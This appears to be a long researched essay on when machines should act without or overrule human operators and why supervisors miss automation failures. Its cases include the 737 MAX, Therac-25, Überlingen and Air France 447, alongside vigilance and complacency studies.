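A response also has to fit into the time available. The process safety time runs from the start of a fault until the point at which no action can prevent the accident. The reactor in the previous section took 20 minutes to heat from 80 °C to the danger point, so that is its process safety time. With the alarm set at 88 °C, the 20 minutes might go like this:

| Stage | Minutes used | Running total |
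|---|---|---|
| The temperature reaches the alarm setting | 8 | 8 |
| The operator notices the alarm | 2 | 10 |
| She finds the cause | 6 | 16 |
| She opens the coolant valve | 3 | 19 |
| The coolant takes effect | 1 | 20 |

She succeeds with no time to spare. If she is on the telephone for a minute when the alarm sounds, she is too late. Designers can save time at any stage, for example by lowering the alarm threshold, showing the cause on the display or putting the valve control within her reach.

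Some organisations build in a margin by allowing the operator only half of the process safety time. Under this rule she would have 10 of the 20 minutes, but she needs 11 to notice, diagnose and act, so she would get no credit. Bridges calls this fraction arbitrary and knows of no statistical basis for it. Some margin is clearly sensible, though, since an operator who needs 11 minutes on average will often need more.

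By the usual convention, a simple analysis may use a failure probability of 0.1 for the operator only if the process safety time is at least 20 minutes. Specialists sometimes go down to 0.01 when the operator has more than 40 minutes to respond. These rules reflect a curve in an American handbook of human reliability from the early 1980s. The curve shows a wrong diagnosis becoming less likely as the available time grows, but it assumes there are no other alarms, which is seldom true in an alarm flood.

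### Thirty minutes in a nuclear plant

Nuclear regulators consider how long a plant can stay safe without human help. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects automatic systems to keep it safe for about 30 minutes, according to its guidance for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). Operators may act sooner, for instance to start a safety system that has failed to start by itself, but the case for the plant's safety should not depend on their doing so.

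The 30-minute convention is there to make designers provide big enough safety systems, such as a tank with enough cooling water to last. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from measuring how long operators need, which would differ from one event to another. The convention assumes that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress, facing many alarms and unsure what has happened. If analysis shows that the operators need 40 minutes to work out what to do, the plant has to allow 40.

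Other nuclear conventions differ in length and in when timing starts. The table includes those of the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as ONR describes them. It also includes two editions of the American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8: *ANS 58.8* (1994) and *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019).

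| Convention | Time before the analysis relies on an operator | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| ONR | About 30 minutes | The clock starts when the plant alerts the operators |
| WENRA | 30 minutes | The clock starts at the initiating event |
| IAEA | For example, 30 minutes in the control room and 60 elsewhere | The plant must justify its figure |
| ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1994 | Minimum times that depend on the plant's condition | Separate times apply outside the control room |
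| ANSI/ANS-58.8, 2019 | Time limits for particular actions | The plant calculates, validates and documents them |

When the period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. If instruments take ten minutes to reveal a leak, WENRA's period ends 30 minutes after the leak begins, and ONR's ends 40 minutes after it begins.

A fixed period is easy to check and hard to argue down, but it can be far too long for a simple task. ONR gives the example of a crane driver who hears an alarm. The driver is already at the controls, and the right action is always to stop, so ONR accepts that the driver might be credited with reacting in less than 30 minutes.

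Calculating a time for each action avoids that problem, but the result depends on the quality of the evidence. The US regulator, the NRC, once hoped to settle the question with the 1994 standard. According to the NRC, its advisory committee objected in 1995 because the technical basis for the standard was not available for review. The NRC set no new time rule and relied on improvements that plants had already made, including better training, simulators and the symptom-based procedures that followed Three Mile Island.

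Two cases in the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) show how plants can go wrong when they estimate for themselves how quickly operators can act. In one, the Salem plant in New Jersey changed the procedure operators follow after a small leak to switch the emergency cooling from one water source to another. The new version assumed that they had 11.3 minutes to make the switch. The NRC found too little evidence that they could do it in that time in the hardest case, when a certain valve fails to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crews had shown only that they could handle an easier case.

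The Prairie Island plant in Minnesota discovered that an emergency water intake might not supply enough water after an earthquake if the river was low. The plant decided that operators would shut off less important uses of the water. It assumed they would have time to do this because a canal not designed to withstand earthquakes would last for at least an hour after one. The NRC took enforcement action.

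### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing also tested pilots' response to a failure without reproducing the failure that would require it. The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains how it worked. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

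When Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS operated when it shouldn't, it followed FAA guidance and assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and take "immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls. The guidance quoted by the NTSB doesn't give a response time in seconds. If the nose kept going down, Boeing expected the crew to follow an existing procedure and cut off power to the stabiliser's motor. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The class determines how reliable the equipment has to be, so Boeing's assumptions about the pilots lowered the reliability it had to require.

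Boeing had pilots try the situation in a simulator, but moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a broken sensor, so the pilots had only one problem to deal with. On a real flight, a false angle reading would also make the captain's control column shake to warn of an imminent stall, and trigger alerts that the two pilots' speed and height readings disagreed.

Three crews faced the real problem, and each responded differently. The first was flying a Lion Air aircraft in Indonesia. After several nose-down movements, the captain cut off the motor, switched it back on, and cut it off again when the problem returned. The crew worked through three checklists and completed the flight, trimming by hand.

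A different crew flew the same aircraft, with the same fault, on 29 October 2018. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they countered only partly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to cut off the motor and leave it off. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a larger sensor error. They discussed the cut-off switches and apparently used them, but by then the stabiliser was holding the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the motor was evidently on again. MCAS moved the stabiliser once more and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the total from the two crashes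 to 346.

In Boeing's favour, its assumptions were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance, it used them for all its models, and the first crew showed that pilots could survive the failure. But one success in three shows only that the response was possible, and a designer who relies on it needs to know how often it will work.

In LOPA's terms, the pilots were not independent of the initiating event. The stuck thermometer in the reactor kept the operator's alarm from sounding, whereas the faulty sensor on the 737 MAX activated MCAS and, at the same moment, set off several warnings that pointed to other problems. A test that did not include the sensor fault therefore omitted the main reason a competent crew might respond slowly.

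The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked the FAA to require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It asked the FAA to require the same of other makers of large aircraft and to notify foreign regulators. The NTSB also called for cockpit tools that would show pilots which action to take first when several alerts occur at once.

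The remaining recommendations were to develop validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and to require manufacturers to use them. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that there was no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019, but was concerned that manufacturers seeking approval for a new aircraft still did not commonly use them and were not required to.

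## When may a machine act without the operator or overrule them?

Engineers can give a task to a machine when they cannot show that a person will respond in time. A machine may also overrule the operator, which is harder to justify because the operator may know something the sensors can't detect. Factory machines routinely overrule their operators, though, and the rules for designing these machines treat human vigilance as one of the last safeguards to rely on.

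### Remove the hazard, then guard it

NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US institute for research on workplace safety, ranks five kinds of protection by how well they generally work. Suppose a bakery worker could catch a hand in the blades of a dough mixer. From the most effective to the least, the bakery could:

1. buy its dough ready-made and get rid of the mixer (elimination);
2. replace it with a mixer too weak to injure anyone (substitution);
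3. fit a lid over the blades (an engineering control);
4. train the workers and put up a warning sign (administrative controls); or
5. issue gloves (personal protective equipment), although a glove could catch in the blades and make this injury worse.

Unlike a sign, which workers must notice and obey, a lid protects them even when they are tired or distracted. Asking a colleague to watch the mixer and switch it off would also belong on the fourth level, because it depends on what a person does.

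*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies to new machinery from 20 January 2027, requires a shorter version of this order. Manufacturers must first design hazards out where they can, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. They must allow for predictable misuse, such as reaching into the bowl to scrape it. They must also limit the need for operators to intervene, and reduce operators' strain by avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".

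### Interlocks, stop buttons and padlocks

People are tempted to leave a lid open when it slows their work, so the mixer also needs an interlock. Under the EU regulation, the mixer must not start until the lid is closed, and it must stop if someone opens the lid. If the blades take five seconds to stop and a worker could reach them sooner, the lid must stay locked until the blades have stopped. If part of the interlock breaks, the mixer must stop or stay off. For jobs that need an open lid, the manufacturer can provide a mode in which the blades turn only while the worker holds down a control, and only in conditions that reduce the risk, such as low speed.

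ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard known as ISO 13850, classes the red emergency stop button as a complementary measure and forbids designers to use it as a substitute for other safeguards. The button works only if someone notices the danger and presses the button in time. In an invented example, a machine's blades pull in a worker's sleeve from 30 cm away at one metre per second. The worker has 0.3 seconds to react and may have only one free hand.

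The emergency stop button still matters because guards can fail and designers can overlook hazards. ISO requires that a single human action trigger the stop, and that the stop override every other function without disabling protections such as those that release trapped people. Resetting the button must not restart the machine. The designer must also make the button safe to press without first considering the effects. The operators at Milford Haven had no such simple choice, because shutting down a refinery unit takes many steps and is expensive.

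Someone cleaning inside the mixer needs lockout, not just an emergency stop, because a colleague could reset the stop and press start. The cleaner switches off the power at an isolator, locks the isolator in the off position with her own padlock and keeps the key. She must also release any stored energy, such as pressure in a hydraulic line. *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), a rule from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires a lock on equipment designed to take one, unless the employer can show that a warning tag would protect workers fully.

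ISHN's *OSHA Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout) Standard* explains that only the worker who attached the lock may remove it, with one exception. If she goes home without removing it, the employer may do so after confirming that she is off the site and trying to contact her, and must make sure she knows before she returns to work. When several people work on one machine, each can add a padlock, and the machine stays off until the last one is removed. A junior cleaner can therefore stop a plant manager from restarting a production line without persuading anyone that she is still inside.

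### Shutting down a plant automatically

In a chemical plant, where a lid can't contain a runaway reaction, the nearest equivalent to an interlock is a safety instrumented system, the separate automatic shutdown system described earlier. Suppose the reactor that becomes dangerous at 100 °C has three extra thermometers for this system. If any two read above 95 °C, the system closes the feed valve and fully opens the coolant valve.

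Requiring two of the three thermometers to agree protects against faults in both directions. If one sticks at 80 °C, the other two can still shut the reactor down. If one wrongly reads 120 °C, it can't cause a needless shutdown alone. Engineers usually also design the valves so that electric power or air pressure holds them in their normal positions, and springs move them to their safe positions if the supply fails.

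The operator can trigger the shutdown early, but she should not be able to cancel it just because she thinks the reactor will recover. Technicians need to bypass parts of the system to test them. Without tests, a shutdown valve that has sat still for years could be stuck, and nobody would know until it had to move. But a bypass that someone forgets to remove leaves the plant unprotected, so the system's independence also depends on good maintenance.

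### Therac-25

The Therac-25 showed the danger of replacing interlocks with software. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built it to treat cancer with either a weak electron beam or X-rays, which it produced by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The main hazard was the strong beam coming on without the target in its path. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but AECL left much of that protection to software on the Therac-25.

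Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 radiation therapy machines gave six patients massive overdoses, killing at least three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. Because of a programming error, the software registered only part of the change. When she started the treatment, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose much lower than prescribed.

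The operator's manual did not explain the message. The machine often paused for minor faults, and operators could resume by pressing one key, up to five times in a row. The operator pressed it, and the patient received a second overdose as he tried to get up. The camera in the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she had only the machine's false reading to go by.

The Therac-20 software contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, students who entered settings in unusual ways sometimes blew the Therac-20's fuses, but its hardware kept the beam from coming on. AECL had left programming errors out of its safety analysis of the Therac-25, yet it put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion.

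AECL eventually added an independent hardware circuit to cut off the beam, replaced the cryptic messages, and made operators re-enter the treatment settings after a dose fault. Modern shutdown systems use a lot of software for safety functions, but in the Therac-25 the software that set up the beam was also the main protection against setting it up wrongly.

### Can the pilot overrule the computer?

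Stopping a mixer makes it safe, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying. Aircraft designers have therefore disagreed about how much a computer should limit what the pilot can do. Airliners with electronic flight controls have envelope protection, software that keeps the aircraft within limits such as a maximum bank angle and a minimum safe speed.

On an Airbus A320 in its normal mode, the pilot cannot exceed the flight computers' limits. For example, if she holds the stick fully to one side, the aircraft stops rolling at a bank of 67 degrees. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel pushes back when the bank passes about 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes harder can keep rolling. Boeing's approach fits more easily with the pilot's final authority over the flight.

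Airbus's approach is most useful in an emergency such as an unexpected mountain ahead. The pilot can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the steepest climb the wings can provide, without judging how close she is to a stall. Defenders of Boeing's approach answer that designers cannot foresee every emergency. They often cite a China Airlines 747 that fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew pulled out of the dive at about five times the force of gravity, twice the usual design limit, and everyone survived. But a limit on the bank angle might have prevented the dive.

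Hard limits also depend on accurate sensor readings. In October 2008, one of the three air data units on a Qantas Airbus A330 began sending false readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The flight control computers had a method for rejecting bad readings, but it failed for spikes about 1.2 seconds apart. The computers twice pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The captain pulled back, but at first this had no effect, and 119 people were injured. Australian investigators knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340.

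### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

The US Air Force allows a more drastic intervention for the narrower purpose of preventing crashes into the ground. Since 2014 it has equipped F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

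Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns, and a warning is useless to someone who has fainted. In 2016, a student pilot passed out this way over Arizona. His jet dived while an instructor in another aircraft shouted at him to recover, and its automatic ground-collision avoidance system pulled it up before he was fully awake. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and its contractors credited the system with saving at least ten aircraft and their pilots. The exact number is uncertain because some of the other pilots might have pulled up by themselves, but the system almost certainly saved the student.

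The designers ranked preventing collisions third among the system's aims, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The system therefore waits until later than a pilot would normally pull up, and the pilot can override it. A system that interrupted ordinary low flying would annoy pilots, who might then switch it off.

### Überlingen, 2002

Airliners carry a system called TCAS to keep them from hitting each other. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and, if two are on course to collide, instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves. In 2002, not every crew was clear on what to do if an air traffic controller gave the opposite instruction.

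On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was working at two positions while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled part of the system that would have warned him of the conflict, and he noticed it late.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
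| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board, many of them children. The controller did not know what instructions either crew had received from TCAS. German investigators found that international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid.

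The crews collided because one followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. They would have avoided the collision if both had obeyed TCAS, or if the Boeing had stayed level while the other crew obeyed the controller. Crews therefore need a clear rule about which source to follow, even when either one gives good advice. TCAS is the better choice for the last few seconds because it updates about once a second and coordinates the two aircraft directly.

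In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made that priority explicit. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if it contradicts the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

### Supervising a driverless machine

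The EU's machinery regulation covers supervisors who may be far from the machine, such as a farmer who monitors a driverless tractor from her kitchen. The regulation calls this a supervisory function and defines it as remote surveillance that need not be permanent. The farmer may use this function only to stop the tractor, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. She cannot use it to drive the tractor around the field.

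The tractor's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when it is carrying out the farmer's orders. Depending on the risk, the tractor must also work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or do both. The farmer must receive a complete and accurate view of the tractor's operation and an alert when she needs to intervene. The tractor must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

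One provision allows the farmer's commands to work only when she can see the tractor and its working area, directly or through a camera, and when its protective devices are operational. These conditions make sense for starting the tractor, but the provision oddly applies them to stopping it too. Read literally, it would block her remote stop command when the camera failed, which is when she might most want to use it. The tractor's own safety functions should reduce the danger, but a safer rule would let her stop the tractor even when she can't see it.

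These provisions come from the regulation as it stood in May 2026. An amendment that July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, changed how the machinery rules fit with the EU's AI Act. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the amendment moved machinery out of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI and towards sector-specific rules.

### Reactors that don't need their operators

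The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further in Part 53, its licensing rules for new reactors, published on 30 March 2026. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* describes a plant that can deal with accidents without human help. Its designers must show that it meets its safety limits without relying on anything the operators do. Its safety features must also keep working despite any mistake the operators could credibly make. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started automatically, and the operators then reduced the flow. A plant that depended on pumps its operators could turn down like this would not qualify.

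One member of the public asked the NRC to add "digital software/controls" to the listed ways of meeting this standard. NRC (2026) refused because it wanted highly robust mechanisms, such as inherent features of the design or engineered protections against human error. One such inherent feature is a core that, because of its physics, produces less power as it heats up. Software would need evidence that it works.

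Another commenter worried that the draft required every layer of protection to be independent of people. The NRC agreed that this was unnecessary and changed the wording. Under the new wording, the plant must not depend on any important human action, but operators can still contribute.

Even these plants must have licensed operators who monitor the reactor continually. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires that operators be able to shut down the reactor immediately from wherever they are working. New plants of every kind must also show directly whether relief valves are open or closed, and indicate automatically when someone has bypassed a safety system.

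The operators also keep some discretion. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, one of them can approve a departure from the plant's licence in an emergency if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would clearly provide it. But an automatic system can block a grid demand for more power without an operator's prior approval if meeting it could make the plant unsafe.

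Some in the industry think the NRC still asks too much. One commenter argued that requiring plant simulators for operator training is excessive if no safety function depends on the operators. The NRC kept the requirement, which is a reasonable precaution for new designs because their safety analyses may contain mistakes that only experience will reveal.

### Conditions for leaving the person out

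These fields are most willing to let a machine act alone when its function is narrow. A lid switch on a bakery machine responds to one condition with one action, so engineers can test nearly everything it might do. A system that managed the whole bakery would face far more situations than anyone could test.

A known safe state also helps. Stopping the mixer is almost always safe, so the interlock needs no judgment about when to do it. An aircraft in flight has no such state, which is one reason the F-16 system intervenes for only a few seconds and then returns control to the pilot. Operators can nearly always stop a machine but often cannot prevent it from stopping, because a needless stop usually costs money while a missed one can kill someone.

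The automatic system also needs sensors that don't fail when the hazard it protects against occurs, and evidence that it works in realistic conditions. The original MCAS on the 737 MAX had a narrow function but met neither requirement, because it relied on a single sensor and Boeing's simulator tests didn't include a failure of that sensor.

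## Why do people miss the failures of reliable machines, and what helps?

Few machines meet all of these conditions, so organisations usually keep a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes people worse at this job. She starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible, leaving them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate".

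The tasks left to the operator are often the hardest. She has to notice that the automation has failed, work out why, and run the process by hand while it is behaving strangely. This takes more skill than normal operation, but she gets little practice because the automation usually runs the process. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while novices overshot and had to correct. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may run the process like a novice again. When the temperature swings, she will also struggle to tell whether the plant or her own handling is at fault.

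The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. In manually controlled plants, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls to see how the process was behaving. An operator who takes over from a failed automatic controller may have only seconds to do this.

Checking the machine while it works is no easier. If a company installed a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and weigh them faster, nobody can check each decision in real time. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

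Early automated plants partly avoided these problems because their supervisors had once run them by hand. Later generations would not have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the largest investment in training.

Her paper is an argument, not an experiment, and it covers several ways supervisors can fail. Their attention may fade, or they may be busy with something else because the machine usually works. They may have lost track of what the machine is doing, or forgotten how to do its job. Researchers have studied each of these failures separately, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

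### Half an hour of attention

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols searched their radar screens for German submarines, and missed more of them the longer they watched. The airmen were well trained and had good reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why they were missing submarines.

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a very dull task that Mackworth built. People watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step every second, for up to two hours and reported each time they saw it skip a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or 1% of its movements. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the work of tank crews, the watchers' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. A half-hour break restored it completely. Telling people to expect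 more skips at a certain point made no difference.

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. The watcher may become worse at telling a skip from an ordinary step, or she may see skips just as well but become less willing to report anything doubtful. A watcher who is only growing more cautious will also make fewer false reports, which helps to separate the two explanations.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which people searched rows of six disks for one that was slightly larger. The larger disk appeared in 2% to 36% of rows, depending on the group. Groups with rarer targets found a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms. Detections and false alarms both tended to fall as the session went on, but people's ability to tell the rows apart did not. Other experiments have found that this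 ability does decline. People may also stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from the other explanations for missed targets.

Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that people cannot monitor for rare faults for more than about half an hour, so automatic alarms must do it. This conclusion may be too strong for a control room. In some experiments where people watched 6 to 36 sources, their performance hardly declined over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout.

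### One rejection in eleven

Reviewers can reasonably become more cautious about rejecting a machine's outputs as they gain experience. Suppose a machine produces 1,000 outputs, 10 of which contain errors (all figures are invented). A reviewer who catches half of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the good outputs makes 5 correct rejections and about 50 wrong ones, so only about 1 in 11 of her rejections is right.

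If the machine improves and her skill stays the same, her rejections become less accurate:

| Errors in 1,000 outputs | Errors caught | Good outputs rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 45 | About 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 5 | About 50 | About 1 in 11 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | About 50 | About 1 in 100 |

Her colleagues will notice the 50 needless rejections, which cause delays and arguments, long before anyone notices the errors she missed. She may respond by rejecting only what looks clearly wrong. Suppose she rejects 1% of the good outputs and catches 3 of the 10 errors. Nearly 1 in 4 of her rejections is right, so her judgement seems to have improved, but 7 errors get through instead of 5. The same calculation applies to people who approve the actions of AI agents all day.

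Her review was still useful at the start, because it halved the number of errors that got through. Whether that justified 50 needless rejections depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A hospital might accept 50 repeated checks to prevent five wrong doses, but a shop probably wouldn't do the same to prevent five wrong product descriptions.

### Trusting a machine that usually works

A supervisor who is wide awake can still miss a failure if she is looking at something else. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* with 40 people in a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants steered with a joystick and managed the fuel while software monitored the system for malfunctions. The software missed some, and the participants were supposed to catch those.

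In one experiment, some participants used software that always caught the same share of malfunctions, while others used software whose reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group was much worse at noticing the malfunctions the software missed.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail a version with 24 adults. The pointers on four gauges showed 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. The software caught 14 of them when its reliability was high and 9 when it was low. People whose software varied in reliability soon noticed more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while the detection rate of those whose software stayed constant remained low. When the researchers turned the software off for the last 20 minutes, the people who had used the constant software improved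 but did not catch up.

People became complacent even about software that consistently missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions. The researchers' explanation is that people form an early opinion of a machine and keep it unless its behaviour changes. The groups were too small to show that the level of reliability doesn't matter, and results from software this unreliable are a poor guide to how people supervise equipment that fails once a year.

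In another condition of the 1993 experiments, people only had to monitor, and they detected failures very efficiently whether the software's reliability was constant or variable. So in these experiments, people missed failures because other work competed for their attention, as it does for a pilot who monitors the flight while sending messages to the airline.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objects to the word "complacency". In 2004, he and Erik Hollnagel argued that investigators often infer complacency from a missed failure and then use it to explain the same failure, which adds only blame. The coding manual for NASA's aviation incident reports supports their complaint, because it defined complacency partly as "self-satisfaction", as though the problem were the pilot's character.

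The experiments rebut the charge of circularity, because the researchers changed the software and measured how many failures people noticed. They also support Dekker's argument about blame, since similar people did well or badly depending on how the software behaved and what else they had to do, and the researchers had told them to concentrate on the other two tasks. An investigator who suspects complacency should therefore ask how often a sensible operator would have checked the machine, and what the operator would have had to neglect to check it more often.

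Automation bias is a related problem in which a person follows a machine despite having evidence that it is wrong. In two experiments published in July 2026, physicians decided whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. In one experiment the treatment worked equally well for both groups, and in the other it worked for neither. The physicians could have discovered this from the information they had, but they relied on the AI's classifications.

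### Losing track of what the machine is doing

Someone who notices a failure at once may still not know what to do, because she has not been following the task. In a 1995 study by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a choice. The researchers varied how much control each person kept. When the system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide for themselves. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought people lost awareness mainly because they had gone from working out decisions to watching a computer make them.

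Four years later, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* tested the question on a faster-moving task, with 30 people and several automation failures. In normal conditions, people performed best when the computer carried out the actions, but this made it harder for them to recover when the automation failed.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues found the same trade-off in 2014, in the pooled analysis of 18 experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning later questioned. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure. These harms were greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. The nuclear operators Jamieson and Skraaning studied did not fit this pattern, so it may not hold for every experienced crew. The trade-off is still a good reason to test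 new automation by making it fail, because a trial in normal conditions will mostly show the benefits.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, at night, with the captain on a rest break. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and the automatic thrust disconnected, and the two first officers suddenly had to fly by hand. The flight computers also turned off the envelope protection that normally prevents a stall.

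Valid speed readings returned within about a minute. By then the pilot flying had raised the nose, and the aircraft was climbing towards 38,000 feet and losing speed. It stalled, meaning the wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

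The warning may have added to the confusion. At very low measured speeds the computers treated the readings as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed rose enough for the warning to start again.

The crew noticed the problem within seconds, so better vigilance would not have saved this flight. They did not understand the situation they had taken over, and French investigators found that the first officers had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar aircraft and landed safely, but as with the 737 MAX, this does not prove that most crews would cope.

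### Which skills fade?

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots on a similar failure in a Boeing 747 simulator. They had secretly disabled the alerts that normally identify instrument failures, and the second pilot followed instructions but offered no advice. All the pilots noticed that something was wrong with the airspeed, and all but one checked other instruments, but 15 of the 16 still let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots resolved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the rest had between four and 13.

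The pilots' basic handling had lasted much better than their ability to keep track of the flight. Even those who seldom practised were only a little rusty at scanning the instruments and moving the controls. But when the researchers took away the navigation computer, only one pilot in 16 flew the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum permitted height. A 1971 study had found the same difference between these skills in pilots who did not fly for four months.

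Pilots also reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight more often on autopilot (20% of the time) than when flying by hand without guidance cues (7%). Those whose minds wandered most had the most stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following the automation lose the skill of following a flight. This is plausible, but weaker pilots may be more easily distracted, and the researchers had no earlier tests of the same 16 pilots to compare.

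Doctors may be affected too. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The study covered only examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. If the earlier rate had held, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

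The researchers did not assign examinations to the two periods at random, so something else may have changed between them. Sánchez mentions seasonal effects and a different mix of patients. The later group contained fewer women, which should have raised the detection rate because men are more likely to have adenomas. More worryingly, the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

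Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 28 years. The doctors may instead have changed how they look at the screen. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved less when the software was on. A changed habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but we can't tell from the Polish data which it was.

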